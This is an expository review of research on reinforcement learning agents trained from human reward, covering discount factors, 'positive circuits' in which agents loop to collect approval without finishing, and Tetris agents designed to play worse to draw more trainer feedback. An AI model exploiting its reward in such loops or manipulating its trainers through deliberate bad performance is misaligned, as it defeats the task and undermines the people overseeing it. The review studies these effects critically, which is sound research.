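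A coded reward can correct a trainer's mistakes, if someone can write one. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, describe human feedback as rich in information but flawed, since people make mistakes, accept mediocre work and get bored. They consider coded reward flawless because it defines success, though it carries little information. An agent that learns from coded reward starts slowly, but it can keep improving after a TAMER agent has levelled off.

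They therefore tried eight ways of combining Sarsa and TAMER in mountain car, using approval models from one expert trainer and one average trainer. Four ended up performing better than either method alone. One of these adds predicted approval to Sarsa's estimate of each action's value when choosing an action, then reduces the weight on approval by 2% after every attempt. After 100 attempts, approval has about 13% of its original weight, so the agent's choices depend more on the coded reward than they did at the start.

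In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011) then had the agent learn from a trainer and the coded reward at the same time. Two of the researchers acted as trainers, each for 10 attempts out of 500. In one version, the agent used predicted approval only to choose its present action. These agents did better than Sarsa whether training began at the start or after 20 or 60 attempts. In the other, the program added predicted approval to the coded reward, so the agent also counted the approval it expected to receive later.

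The second version improved while the trainer was present. Its performance collapsed within 50 attempts after the trainer stopped, and took roughly another 100 attempts to recover. Knox, Setapen and Stone attribute the collapse to how the learning algorithm had been adding up predicted approval from later and later steps.

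## Loops that collect approval without finishing the task, 2012

Knox and Stone compared the discount factors in earlier work on human reward and found that every agent had been short-sighted. Most of the values lay between 0.7 and 0.9, whereas designers who write the reward themselves rarely go below 0.9. A controller for an artificial limb was short-sighted even with γ = 0.99, because it acted every 5 milliseconds and a reward one second away kept only 13% of its value. Nobody had remarked on the pattern, and Knox and Stone had to ask the researchers for the discount factors used in three of the publications.

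Knox and Stone proposed an explanation for these loops at a robotics conference in September 2012 and gave a fuller account in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2015. They call the loops the positive circuits problem. Trainers mostly give positive reward, and reaching the goal ends that reward, so an agent that plans far enough ahead gets more reward by never finishing the task.

### Why a loop can be worth more than the goal

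A circuit is a series of actions that brings the agent back to where it started. Nearly every task has some. Kermitbot, for example, can walk in a circle, step back and forth, or push against a wall and stay in the same cell. A circuit is positive if the predicted human reward over one pass adds up to more than zero.

With γ = 1, the agent counts all future reward in full. Each pass around a circuit with positive total reward adds the same amount, so the return from circling forever is infinite. Reaching the goal ends the attempt, so the return from that path is finite. The trainer cannot fix this with a bigger reward at the goal, because that reward would also be finite.

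With γ below 1, both returns are finite and the agent has to compare them. Suppose a loop earns an average of 0.5 a step:

loop = 0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5 / (1 − γ)

Suppose also that the goal is ten steps away, and that the trainer has taught the robot to expect a reward of 1 for each of those steps:

path = 1 + γ + … + γ⁹ = (1 − γ¹⁰) / (1 − γ)

| γ | Return from looping forever | Return from walking to the goal |
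|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 9.6 |
| 1 | infinite | 10 |

Both formulas divide by 1 − γ, so the loop is worth more when 0.5 is greater than 1 − γ¹⁰, which is true once γ exceeds about 0.93. At γ = 0.99, the trainer would have to add about 44 to the last step's reward to make the path worth as much as the loop. Kermitbot's trainers would have to make about 44 extra key presses in a fraction of a second.

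The threshold also drops as the robot nears the goal, because less reward is left to collect on the way. One step from the goal, finishing is worth only 1. If the robot can find a 0.5 loop there, looping is worth more at any γ above 0.5. A robot with a moderate discount factor might therefore walk almost all the way to the water and then circle in front of it.

Such loops were known before anyone connected them with human trainers. Knox and Stone cite a 1998 experiment in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle. Its designers had added a bonus to help it towards a goal, and it rode in loops to collect the bonus repeatedly. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace such "bugs" to bonuses that do not come from a potential, meaning a fixed score for each state. If the bonus for each move is the change in that score, the bonuses over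 any round trip add up to zero when there is no discounting. A programmer can arrange this in a line of code, but a person giving rewards by pressing two keys would have to keep track of the scores by intuition.

### How positive trainers are

Knox and Stone measured how far trainers lean towards praise using the logs of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 27 on Tetris and 19 on mountain car. For 45 of the 46, total positive reward was larger than total negative reward. The remaining person, a mountain car trainer, had given equal amounts of each.

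Eight of the Tetris trainers had agents that could not clear ten lines a game, and many of those agents averaged less than one. All eight trainers still gave more reward than punishment, so good performance doesn't explain the imbalance. Sophie's trainers also tended to give more reward than punishment.

A positive total reward does not guarantee that any loop earns a net positive reward, though. If a trainer punishes each step back as strongly as they praise each step forward, a robot gains nothing by moving back and forth, but it still collects a positive total if it mostly goes the right way.

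Few people are likely to be that even-handed, and Kermitbot's approval model makes it harder because it predicts 0 for every move until the trainer gives feedback. If the trainer has praised a step forward and never judged the step back, the pair already adds up to +1. To remove that circuit, the trainer has to wait for the robot to step back and then punish it at least as strongly as they praised the step forward, and repeat this for every such pair in the maze. Knox and Stone suspect that rewarding an agent without creating any positive circuit "may be severely unnatural for a trainer".

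### Nineteen recorded trainers

In the mountain car experiment, Knox and Stone trained new agents on 19 frozen approval models so that they could change γ while holding the trainer's approval fixed. They tried 15 values from 0 to 1 with each model and looked at the last 500 of 4,000 attempts. All 19 models produced the worst possible score at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99.

For 16 of the 19 models, every γ that led to the worst possible score earned more predicted approval per attempt than any γ that led to a better score. The other three models deviated from this pattern by at most 15%.

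At γ = 1, the cars performed well at first, for a period that varied by model, then quickly got worse until they were hitting the 400-step limit. Someone who stopped the experiment early could have concluded that far-sighted cars learn the task well.

At γ = 1, the result does not depend much on the learning program, because once a positive circuit exists, repeating it forever is one of the best policies. For values between 0 and 1, Knox and Stone caution that a different program might have found policies that earn more approval.

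The larger caveat is that the trainers had been teaching myopic cars. Knox and Stone strongly suspect that trainers adjust to the learner in front of them. Someone teaching a myopic car has good reason to praise each good push as it happens, and a far-sighted car can keep collecting that praise by repeating a loop. The loops may also have passed through situations that the trainer seldom judged, where the model was extrapolating from praise for something else.

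### Forty-two live trainers

Knox and Stone used the episodic version of Kermitbot's maze to see what people do when the agent plans ahead. They randomly assigned each online worker to a robot with a γ of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, recruiting ten people for each value. They excluded workers with incomplete logs or mistyped codes, and three who had given almost no feedback. This left 42 workers (10, 8, 10, 7 and 7, in order of increasing γ).

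The robots ran a new program, VI-TAMER, which learns the approval model as TAMER does but also plans with it. It plans by value iteration, which repeatedly recalculates each cell's value from the reward there and the values of the neighboring cells. The program updated all 30 cells about 40 times between moves, so the robot was nearly always following the best plan for the approval it currently expected, with a lag of a few moves at most. Poor planning therefore would not explain a failure to reach the water.

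Success fell steadily as γ rose. Knox and Stone compared how many robots in each group reached the water all five times:

| Comparison | p-value |
|---|---|
| γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 | 0.4444 |
| γ = 0 and γ = 0.9 | 0.0325 |
| γ = 0 and γ = 1 | 0.0006 |

A p-value of 0.0006 means that if γ made no difference, a gap this large would turn up about six times in 10,000. The three p-values are consistent with full success by all ten robots at γ = 0, seven of eight at γ = 0.7, five of ten at γ = 0.9 and one of seven at γ = 1. The groups were too small to tell whether γ = 0.7 does any harm.

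The study assigned robots to participants at random, so it gives good evidence that the discount factor caused the drop in this maze. The evidence that positive circuits were the mechanism is less direct. Knox and Stone call that explanation speculative, and it rests on two further findings.

One piece of evidence comes from the balance of reward and punishment. At each value of γ, the robots that never reached the water were those whose trainers gave a ratio of reward to punishment above a certain threshold. This threshold fell as γ rose, so more far-sighted robots could fail at lower ratios. The pattern makes much more sense if praise kept the robots from finishing, since it would be odd for people to praise a robot more because it kept failing.

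The other comes from searching the finished approval models. A maze with 30 cells is small enough to check exactly for routes that return to the same cell with a profit. Knox and Stone found at least one in 35 of the 42 models, or 83.3%. With γ = 1, those 35 robots would never choose to finish. (The overview in Knox and Stone's 2015 article misprints the figure as 86.6%. Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, give 66.7%, which in the original study is the share of trainers who gave more reward than punishment.)

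None of the seven models without a positive circuit came from the γ = 0 group, so all ten models in that group had one. By the counts above, all ten of these myopic robots still reached the water every time. The circuits had no effect on them because a robot with γ = 0 never adds up the approval from the steps of a loop.

### Trainers who turned to punishment

The live trainers were less positive than the 46 in the logs, and the difference depended on γ. At γ = 0, all ten gave more reward than punishment. At γ = 0.7, five of eight did, two gave more punishment, and one gave equal amounts. At γ = 0.99 and γ = 1, most gave more punishment than reward. No earlier study had reported this result or let people train an agent that looked so far ahead.

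Knox and Stone suggest two reasons why trainers were stricter when γ was high. Generous trainers tend to fail at high γ, so those who succeed are stricter on average. Trainers may also change their habits in response to the robot. The first reason applies only to comparisons among successful trainers, where the correlation between γ and the ratio of reward to punishment was −0.76. Across all 42 trainers, including those who failed, the correlation was still −0.54. Since the researchers had assigned the robots at random, at least part of the shift must come from trainers adapting. One trainer, for example, decided that only the punishment key worked.

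Punishment was a sensible response, even if the trainers did not know why. VI-TAMER updated its model after every step, and it counted steps when the trainer pressed nothing as feedback of 0. When a trainer stops responding, the predicted approval therefore shrinks toward zero but never below it, and at γ = 1 a loop that earns any approval is worth more than the water. Ignoring a looping robot would not get it out of the loop, because only punishment can push the loop's total below zero.

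Many trainers didn't punish enough, or in the right places, to prevent positive circuits, which are loops that earn more reward than punishment. Half of those who gave mostly punishment still left one somewhere in the model. The seven who left none all gave less than 0.63 units of reward for each unit of punishment.

The shift also limits what we can learn from the frozen mountain car models, since live trainers respond to a looping robot. But these trainers still mostly failed at γ = 1, so adapting reduced the problem without solving it, at least in sessions of about four minutes. We can't tell from this study whether people would learn to manage such a robot over several hours.

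### Why punishment alone is no cure

If praise causes the loops, a designer could make every reward negative. For example, the approval key could give −0.1 and the disapproval key −1. Each pass through a loop would then lower the robot's total reward, so the robot would maximize its reward by finishing as soon as possible.

Knox and Stone reject an all-negative reward scale because it works only if the designer already knows that every way of ending the task is a success. They describe a version of the maze with a black pit that is closer to the start than the water and ends the attempt if the robot falls in. If every step earns a reward of −1 and the pit is five steps away, jumping in totals −5 and walking to the water totals −19, so the robot would learn to jump into the pit. Driving to a destination poses the same problem, since a car can usually crash sooner than it can arrive. The trainer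 needs to be able to mark one ending as good and another as bad, which an all-negative scale mostly prevents.

Designers who know how a task ends use that knowledge to choose whether its rewards are positive or negative. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) describes a system that learns reward as a small tree of rules. The paper reports using only negative rewards for a landing task, where the end of an attempt generally means success, and positive rewards for two fixed-length tasks, where the agent can't change when the attempt ends.

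The sign of the reward can hide whether an agent has learned anything. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for learning programs, includes a task with three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or step into the third and end the attempt. Every step earns +1 in one version and −1 in the other. A program that happens to predict negative reward everywhere will do very well on the second version and badly on the first, without having learned the difference between any two actions.

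Knox and Stone mention another option, in which the trainer's praise is left unchanged and the program treats the end state as though it yielded a positive reward forever, instead of 0. They consider this more biologically natural, since an animal that finishes one activity is free to earn reward from another. They did not test it directly.

### Approval, planning or the ending

The same loops also occur when nobody is giving approval, so people praising too much and machines exploiting it can't be the only cause.

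In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied agents that learn by imitation. A second program scores how closely each action resembles an expert's demonstrations, and the agent treats that score as its reward. The agent has an incentive to circle near the states the expert visited and never finish if the score can't be negative, and tends to end the attempt early if the score can't be positive. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these survival bias and termination bias, and attributes both to the program implicitly giving the end state a value of 0.

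Kostrikov and colleagues gave a simulated hopping robot, whose task rewards it for staying up, an untrained scoring program that returned the same positive score for every action. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's performance, because its total score grew the longer it stayed up. On a task where a robot arm had to reach a block quickly, a scoring formula that was always positive failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations. When they let the program learn a value for the end state too, the arm learned the task.

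The task's ending is therefore a large part of the problem. Approval still matters because it determines which of the two biases an agent gets, and people's habit of praising pushes the agent towards the one that keeps it from finishing.

Whether an agent gets stuck in a loop also depends on whether it plans ahead. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examined this in agents that learn from comparisons, where a judge picks the better of two short clips. If both clips are the same length, adding 1 to the reward for every step raises both totals equally and leaves the comparison unchanged, so the judge's choices don't determine whether a loop's total reward is positive or negative. That arbitrary sign determines whether an agent that plans without discounting finishes the task. An agent that takes the highest-scoring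 next action isn't affected, because adding 1 to every action's score doesn't change which is highest.

The test used 90 small mazes, with a formula in place of a human judge. The planning agent and the one-step agent performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's reward correctly predicted which agent would do better. Planning sometimes did better, for example when the right behaviour was to finish and the best loop's reward was negative, because the planner's bias towards ending happened to help it.

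Knox and colleagues also describe feedback that would be safe for any planner. If the best action in every situation scores exactly 0 and every worse action scores less, no loop can produce a positive total, and the choice of γ stops mattering. Unlike the all-negative scale, this one doesn't penalize the right move, so the trainer can still steer the robot away from the pit by punishing the steps that lead to it. The trainer would have to stay silent when the robot does well and punish each mistake. The 46 trainers in the logs did almost the reverse. Even in the mazes with perfectly consistent computer-generated judgements, the learned scores only came close to 0.

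A loop occurs only when repeated approval gives a net gain, the agent adds up future approval, and finishing the task stops the approval. In the 2012 studies, the adding up seems to be the main problem. A trainer who praises a step towards the water usually means that it was the right move, but the planner treats the praise as reward to accumulate. Setting the discount factor γ to 0 avoids this mistake, and Knox and Stone recommended low discount factors for tasks with a goal. They did not call γ = 0 ideal, because different instructions or a different scale for the keys might change the results.

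Changing how the task ends is easier than changing people's habits, and the agent can keep planning. Knox and Stone's next experiment kept the maze and the two keys but let the reward continue after the robot reached the water.

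## Planning ahead for approval without looping, 2013 to 2015

To let the reward continue, the program recorded reaching the water as an ordinary move that led back to the start. In their March 2013 conference paper, Knox and Stone call this "simply tricking the agent" into experiencing the task as continuing.

The trick gives the water a value equal to what a robot at the start can expect, discounted by one step.

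The loops are still there, but repeated trips to the water now form a positive circuit too. In the earlier example, a loop earns 0.5 a step and the route to the water earns 1 a step. Endless looping is therefore worth 0.5/(1 − γ) and endless trips are worth 1/(1 − γ), twice as much at every γ below 1. The remedy works as long as no other circuit earns more. If a trainer praised the robot more heavily in some corner of the maze than on the route, the robot could still end up circling in that corner.

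### When generous praise is harmless

Suppose a generous trainer gives *c* more reward for every move than a stricter trainer would. In a continuing task, this raises the robot's return by

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, the increase is 100 whatever the robot does, so the policy that was best before is still the best.

In an episodic task, the extra reward stops when the attempt ends. An attempt of *n* moves gains

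c + γc + … + γⁿ⁻¹c = c(1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ)

This amount depends on *n*. A robot that walks straight to the water in 19 moves gains 17.4, while one that never reaches it gains the full 100.

Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference in *Reward Centering* with a maze in which every step earns −1 until the agent reaches the goal. The best policy is to take the shortest route. Adding 1 to every reward makes them all 0, so every policy is equally good. Adding 2 makes each step earn +1, so the best policy is never to reach the goal.

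Real trainers praise some moves more than others and never judge many of them, so the argument can't guarantee that their praise is harmless. It also doesn't cover γ = 1, where every circuit with positive total reward has infinite value and the program has no basis for choosing between them.

### How VI-TAMER plans

The robots again ran VI-TAMER, the planning program from the episodic study. For each cell *s*, it stores a value V(s), the discounted approval it predicts from that cell onwards. It updates these values with one rule:

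V(s) ← maxₐ [Ĥ(s,a) + γV(s′)]

Here s′ is the cell that action *a* leads to, which the program looks up on a map of the maze. The robot takes the action with the highest total inside the brackets. With γ = 0, the second term disappears and VI-TAMER chooses actions the same way TAMER does.

Suppose the approval model predicts 1 for the move into the water and 0 for every other move, and all the stored values are still 0. The first sweep through the maze raises the value of the cell beside the water to 1. The next sweep raises the value of the cell before it to 0.99, and after at most 19 sweeps the start has a value of 0.83. All these sweeps fit between two moves, so praise for reaching the water can affect the robot's first move of the next trip.

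### Success at every discount factor below 1

Knox and Stone recruited 25 online workers for each of the five values of γ. Exclusions left 20, 21, 20, 23 and 23 workers, from the lowest γ to the highest. Sessions could now run for ten trips or 450 steps, but the researchers used the old limits to compare success rates. They counted a robot as fully successful if it reached the water five times within 300 steps.

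Success was roughly equal for all values of γ below 1, instead of falling steadily as γ rose, as it had before. It was highest at γ = 0.99, where 19 of 23 robots fully succeeded, compared with 12 of 23 at γ = 1. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.0574), and no other two groups differed significantly either. Knox and Stone knew of no earlier agent that had looked so far ahead and learned successfully from a live trainer's reward.

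In the episodic maze, the robots that never finished had received the most reward relative to punishment. In the continuing maze, by contrast, trainers who gave relatively more reward tended to have more successful robots when γ was 0.9 or lower, as one would expect if people praise robots that do well. Among fully successful trainers, feedback also no longer shifted towards punishment as γ rose from 0 to 0.99.

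Different workers trained the robots in the two versions of the maze, at different times, which weakens the comparison. The two versions are identical for a robot with γ = 0, yet the γ = 0 robots did somewhat worse in the second experiment. That gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2890), or the second group of workers may have been less skilled. Knox and Stone got stronger evidence from a later experiment, described below, in which they randomly assigned workers to the two versions. Robots with the full planner again did far better in the continuing version.

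### What the planners learned besides the route

If robots do equally well with γ = 0 and γ = 0.99, planning ahead seems to have little benefit. Knox and Stone therefore retested the fully successful robots after training, in situations their trainers had not prepared them for.

They first started each robot from ten cells off the best route and gave it 100 steps to find the water. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 robots succeeded from all ten cells. Robots with lower discount factors succeeded less often. A myopic robot has little to guide it in a cell where its trainer never judged a move, whereas a robot that plans ahead can head for cells where the model predicts approval. But robots with different discount factors may also have visited these cells more or less often during training, and so received different amounts of feedback there.

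The researchers then blocked the best route two cells below the water. They set the predicted approval for moving into the blocked cell to 0, because the robot couldn't have learned how its trainer would judge that move.

| γ | Robots trained | Fully successful | Of these, found a way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 23 | 19 | 9 |
| 1 | 23 | 12 | 1 |

No robot with γ below 0.9 found a way round. Discounting probably explains much of the gap between 0.9 and 0.99, because a reward 20 moves away keeps 82% of its value at γ = 0.99 but only 12% at γ = 0.9.

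More than half of the robots with γ = 0.99 still failed. Planning ahead only helps if the trainer's feedback identifies a goal to plan for. Some participants described strategies like giving +1 for every move along the right route and −1 for every other move. The program can learn which route to follow from such feedback, but not that the goal is to reach the water. Feedback that singles out arrival at the water would be more useful when the route changes.

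In Knox and Stone's tests, nine robots found a route to the water that their trainers had not taught them, using feedback about a different route. The trainers already knew a way there, because they had steered the robot to the water themselves before training it. So the tests don't show that a planning agent could learn a policy far superior to the one its trainer had in mind, which Knox and Stone call a "tantalizing prospect."

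### When the program can't check every cell

VI-TAMER can update every cell between moves only because the maze is small. Most tasks have too many states for this, and common learning programs such as Q-learning and Sarsa mainly update the states near the agent. Knox and Stone built a variant, aVI-TAMER, to find out how this local bias affects learning from approval. From the robot's current cell, it tries out 40-move routes on its map and updates only the moves along them. It selects these routes with Upper Confidence Trees, a search method that first succeeded in Go-playing programs.

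In the continuing maze with γ = 0.99, 22 people trained robots with the full planner and 19 trained robots with the local one. Robots with the full planner took an average of 93 steps to first reach the water (median 70), while those with the local planner took 272 (median 250). Robots with the local planner were also much less likely to complete ten trips (p = 0.0001).

The local planner also made fewer updates, a median of 589 per move compared with 4,800. Knox and Stone doubt that this caused the difference. Each cell offers four actions, so even four times as many updates would extend the program's exhaustive search by less than one move.

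The researchers suspect that the cause was positive reward combined with starting values of 0. If the trainer praises the robot's first few moves, the program repeatedly updates the nearby cells, and their values rise above 0. Cells near the water stay at 0 because the program has never updated them, so the robot turns back towards the higher-valued cells, and the program updates those even more. The trainer can't praise moves near the water because the robot never gets close enough to make any. When the researchers ran four recorded training sessions through both programs, they found that the local planner had often never updated the cells far from the robot's path.

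The argument about adding a constant to every reward doesn't apply here, because it assumes the program has calculated all the values correctly. At γ = 0.99, an extra +1 per move raises every correct value by 100. A program that updates a few cells at a time has to add that 100 to each cell separately, and until it finishes, the cells it updated first look better than the rest.

Naik and colleagues found a related problem in experiments without human trainers. Their agent had a continuing task: accepting or rejecting jobs that arrived at a group of servers. They added a constant between −8 and 8 to every reward. This does not change which policy is best, but Q-learning's performance varied greatly with the constant. When the agent estimated the average reward and subtracted it from each reward, it performed about the same with every constant.

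Knox and Stone had suggested a related fix, starting the approval model at an estimate of the average reward instead of 0, but left it for future work. A much higher starting value would make the robot explore the whole maze. Knox and Stone warned that this would frustrate trainers, because the robot would keep doing things they had discouraged and would seem unable to learn.

The local planner did not clearly do better in the continuing task than in the episodic one. Another 18 people trained it in the episodic maze, and their robots did about as well overall. Among robots that completed a perfect 19-move trip early on, there was weak evidence that a smaller share later relapsed into worse routes in the continuing version (four of 11) than in the episodic version (seven of nine; p = 0.0923).

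The result was clearer with the frozen mountain car models. Knox and Stone used a learning program with a similar local bias and found that the continuing version did better at every γ of 0.3 or more. At γ = 0.99, its car reached the top an average of 153 steps sooner. The continuing version still did best at γ = 0.7 and especially badly above 0.9, so it made long planning less harmful but not the best choice.

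### The pit

The last experiment used the maze with the black pit, where punishing every move would teach an episodic robot to jump in. In the continuing version, falling in returned the robot to the start.

Knox and Stone randomly assigned workers to the full or the local planner and to the episodic or the continuing version, with 14 to 16 trainers in each of the four groups. All the robots used γ = 0.99. The full planner's robots were far more likely to reach the water ten times in the continuing version than in the episodic version (p < 0.0001).

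In the episodic version, however, the weaker planner did better than the stronger one. Its robots were more likely to reach the water ten times (p = 0.0365) and appeared to complete more trips overall (p = 0.0615), though they were not significantly faster to get there the first time. The groups were small and the researchers ran a dozen such comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance.

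A plausible explanation, though, is that "failing to achieve an undesirable objective can be better than achieving it," as Knox and Stone put it. At γ = 0.99 in the episodic version, a profitable loop can be worth far more than finishing. The full planner recalculates the value of every cell, so it will find the loop and send the robot there. The local planner checks only some of the possible routes, so it is more likely to miss the loop, and the robot may then carry on to the water.

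They also raise the possibility that a weak planner could do better with a bad objective than with a perfect one. Their results show no sign of this, because the local planner did about equally well in both versions of the task. The more practical concern is that a better planner can make an agent behave worse. A bad objective might also go unnoticed in testing if the planner is too weak to exploit it.

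### Myopic agents for applications, planners for research

Knox and Stone recommended that if people may want to teach an agent a task with a goal, the agent should either learn myopically or experience the task as continuing. They suggested myopic learning for applications at the time, because practical tasks were usually too large for a full planner and the problem of local bias was unsolved. They suggested agents that plan ahead for research, expecting these to bring the greatest long-term gains. They cautioned that other tasks, algorithms, instructions or ways of giving reward might have produced different results.

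In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) hid the end of the task for a different reason. They trained agents to play Atari games from people's comparisons of short clips, and wanted this feedback to be the agent's only guide. The end of a game can reveal that the agent has done something wrong.

Another approach keeps the ending but explicitly teaches the agent that everything after it earns 0. Knox and colleagues found that this brought learned scores closer to the safe pattern, in which the best action always scores 0, but often left some bias towards or against finishing. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that the 0 may be wrong. If finishing frees the agent for other rewarding work, people may take that into account when they judge its behaviour.

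The choice between a myopic agent and a planner also depends on how reliably the trainer judges each step. A myopic agent relies on those judgements at every move, while a planner can go beyond them but can also exploit the trainer's mistakes.

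## Agents built to change how their trainers give feedback, 2012 to 2018

Kermitbot's trainers punished more when their robots planned far ahead, although nobody had designed the robots to have that effect. In 2012, Knox and colleagues built Tetris agents that were meant to change their trainers' behaviour. The agents made worse moves whenever the trainer gave feedback less often. The researchers expected people to keep responding because bad play would get their attention, and the extra feedback to lead to better play.

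### Tetris agents that played worse when trainers went quiet

The agents all used TAMER, which normally makes the move with the highest predicted approval. Knox and colleagues call such moves greedy and sometimes call any other move "misbehavior", although a move that the model rates poorly may actually be a good one. They randomly assigned students at the University of Texas at Austin to three groups:

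- Greedy (19 trainers): the agent always made the move with the highest predicted approval.
- Reactive (30 trainers): the agent was more likely to make a bad move when its trainer had recently given little feedback.
- Yoked (30 trainers): the agent followed the same rule, but used the feedback record of a matched trainer in the reactive group.

If a reactive trainer stops responding around the fiftieth placement, that trainer's agent starts to play badly. The matched yoked agent also starts to play badly around its fiftieth placement, even if its trainer is responding to every move. Yoked trainers therefore faced a similar pattern of bad play but could not start or stop it. If reactive trainers gave more feedback than yoked ones, the cause would be the link between silence and bad play, rather than bad play in general.

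The program measured recent feedback with two running totals, which it updated after every placement:

a ← 0.2a + 1 if the trainer responded, or 0.2a if not

b ← 0.2b + 1

frequency = a / b

Because of the factor of 0.2, earlier placements soon have little effect on the frequency. A trainer who has responded to every placement has a frequency of 1. Missing one placement lowers it to 0.2, and missing a second lowers it to 0.04. A single response then raises it to about 0.81.

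To choose a move, the agent ranked all possible placements by predicted approval and picked out five: the best, the second-best, the one a quarter of the way down, the middle one and the worst. It then chose one of the five at random, with odds that generally shifted towards the worse placements as the frequency fell.

### What the misbehaviour achieved

In the full sample, trainers of misbehaving agents did not give feedback significantly more often than trainers of greedy ones.

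Agents in the reactive and yoked groups also learned less than those in the greedy group. To measure learning, Knox and colleagues froze each approval model at intervals and had it play 20 games greedily, so that deliberate bad moves could not lower the score. The greedy group's models played significantly better than the reactive group's (p = 0.015) and the yoked group's (p = 0.024), which did not differ significantly from each other.

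The researchers then looked only at successful trainers, because an agent that has not yet learned Tetris already plays badly and its trainer would hardly notice a few deliberately bad moves. They kept the trainers whose agents consistently cleared more than ten lines a game, removed anyone matched to an excluded trainer, and left out the first 160 placements. This left 16 greedy, 10 reactive and 10 yoked trainers. The reactive trainers now gave feedback most often, but their lead over the greedy group was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). The agents' play no longer differed significantly between groups.

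Even this weak result may come from how the researchers selected the trainers. They kept 16 of the 19 greedy trainers but only a third of the others. Succeeding with an agent that keeps making bad moves may take an unusually attentive person. If so, the remaining reactive trainers would give more feedback than the greedy group even if misbehaviour had no effect on how much feedback people gave. Comparing the reactive and yoked groups largely avoids this problem, but Knox and colleagues report no significance test for that comparison.

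In their conclusion, they nevertheless present misbehaviour as a proven way to get more feedback, and in their discussion they claim the first causal evidence that it can increase a teacher's attention. Li and colleagues repeated the claim in 2013, writing that these "manipulative agents" had drawn more feedback overall. The full sample provides better evidence that misbehaviour harmed learning than that it increased feedback.

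Knox and colleagues suggested two explanations for the harm. The first is that bad moves produced less useful examples, since learning to tell a mediocre placement from a terrible one does little to help an agent find the best one. Fitting the model to bad moves may even have made its predictions for good moves less accurate. The second is that the trainers became frustrated and judged moves less well. To separate the two, the researchers proposed keeping the recorded moves and replacing everyone's feedback with scores from one fixed formula. If the misbehaving agents still learned less, the moves would be the cause.

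### Manipulation, communication or punishment

Knox and colleagues consider "manipulation" the least speculative description of what the reactive agents did. They also suggest that the bad moves were a form of communication, but do not claim that trainers consciously understood a message. A third possibility is that the agent was punishing its trainer for inattention. They find this more plausible if the trainer cared how well the agent performed, which fits some participants' comments.

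In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent either takes the action it rates highest or explores, trying another action to find out whether it is better. The reactive agents took lower-rated actions to affect the person giving feedback. Knox and colleagues argue that calling this behavior exploration would hide its purpose.

They also warn that an agent able to manipulate its trainer should not always do so, because the extra training is more work for the person. A more sophisticated agent might ask for attention only when its confidence in a decision is low.

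### Trainers who did not know they were teaching

In a companion experiment, Knox and colleagues tried to influence trainers by changing their beliefs about the task. They told 27 students that a Tetris agent was learning from their feedback, and another 30 that they were critiquing a recording of an agent learning. The second group's feedback was in fact training an agent too.

The researchers' main prediction was that people who knew they were teaching would give less feedback once the agent was playing reasonably well. If so, deceiving the trainer might be the best way to get a well-trained agent.

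However, the two groups did not differ significantly over 720 placements in how often they gave feedback or in how well their agents learned to play. Bayes factors favoured no effect over some effect by 4.67 to 1 for feedback frequency and 4.28 to 1 for play. Knox and colleagues took these results as support for telling trainers the truth, which the researchers also preferred on ethical grounds.

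Participants who thought they were judging a recording did not keep giving feedback for longer than the other group, which suggests that feedback does not fade mainly because people think the agent has learned enough. However, both groups responded so often during these short sessions that there may have been little fading to explain.

This experiment came first, and its high response rates led to different instructions in the study on misbehaviour. The original instructions told people which key to press after a good or bad move. The later ones told them to reward or punish the agent if they felt it was necessary. This lowered the baseline response rate and left more room for misbehaviour to raise it.

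### Displays of uncertainty and performance

Li and colleagues tried to influence trainers by showing them information instead of having the agent play badly. In their week-long Tetris study, described earlier, 16 of the 51 volunteers used the ordinary interface, 16 saw a bar graph of the lines their agent had cleared in each game, and 19 saw a graph of how uncertain the agent was about each placement. Li, Whiteson and colleagues analysed the same study further in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*.

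The uncertainty score compared the current situation with earlier situations in which the trainer had given feedback:

U = 0.55d₁ + 0.3d₂ + 0.15d₃

d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances to the three most similar of those situations, measured across the features that describe the board. If the distances are 10, 20 and 40, U is 17.5. Once the trainer responds, the current situation joins the list at a distance of 0. The three distances become 0, 10 and 20, and U falls to 6. The drop is the same whether the trainer presses reward or punishment, and whether or not the judgement is correct.

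Both displays led to more training and more feedback than the ordinary interface:

| Display | Additional training time | Additional feedback | Lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 926.5 |
| Performance | 220% | 165% | 1,241.8 |
| Uncertainty | 128% | 390% | 645.1 |

Both displays produced statistically significant gains in feedback, but neither made a significant difference to play (p = 0.27 for the performance display and 0.24 for the uncertainty display, each compared with no display). Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the performance display as improving play and the uncertainty display as making it worse. The averages differ in those directions, but with fewer than 20 trainers in each group and large variation between trainers, those differences could be due to chance.

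The uncertainty display had a clearer effect on where people gave feedback. Trainers who had it responded to a much wider range of board shapes, including many with the blocks piled up in the middle. Within that group, people who gave more focused feedback ended up with better agents. The groups began to diverge after about 300 placements, when the agents were still improving.

Li and colleagues suspected that some people were pressing keys just to lower the bar on their display. To test this, they took recorded sessions from the group without a display and added random rewards and punishments to placements that had received no feedback. Doing this for 25% of those placements produced agents with about the same final score and average uncertainty as those in the uncertainty group. After the first 400 placements, however, a rate of 50% matched the uncertainty scores better, which might mean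 that trainers became more distracted once the agent stopped improving.

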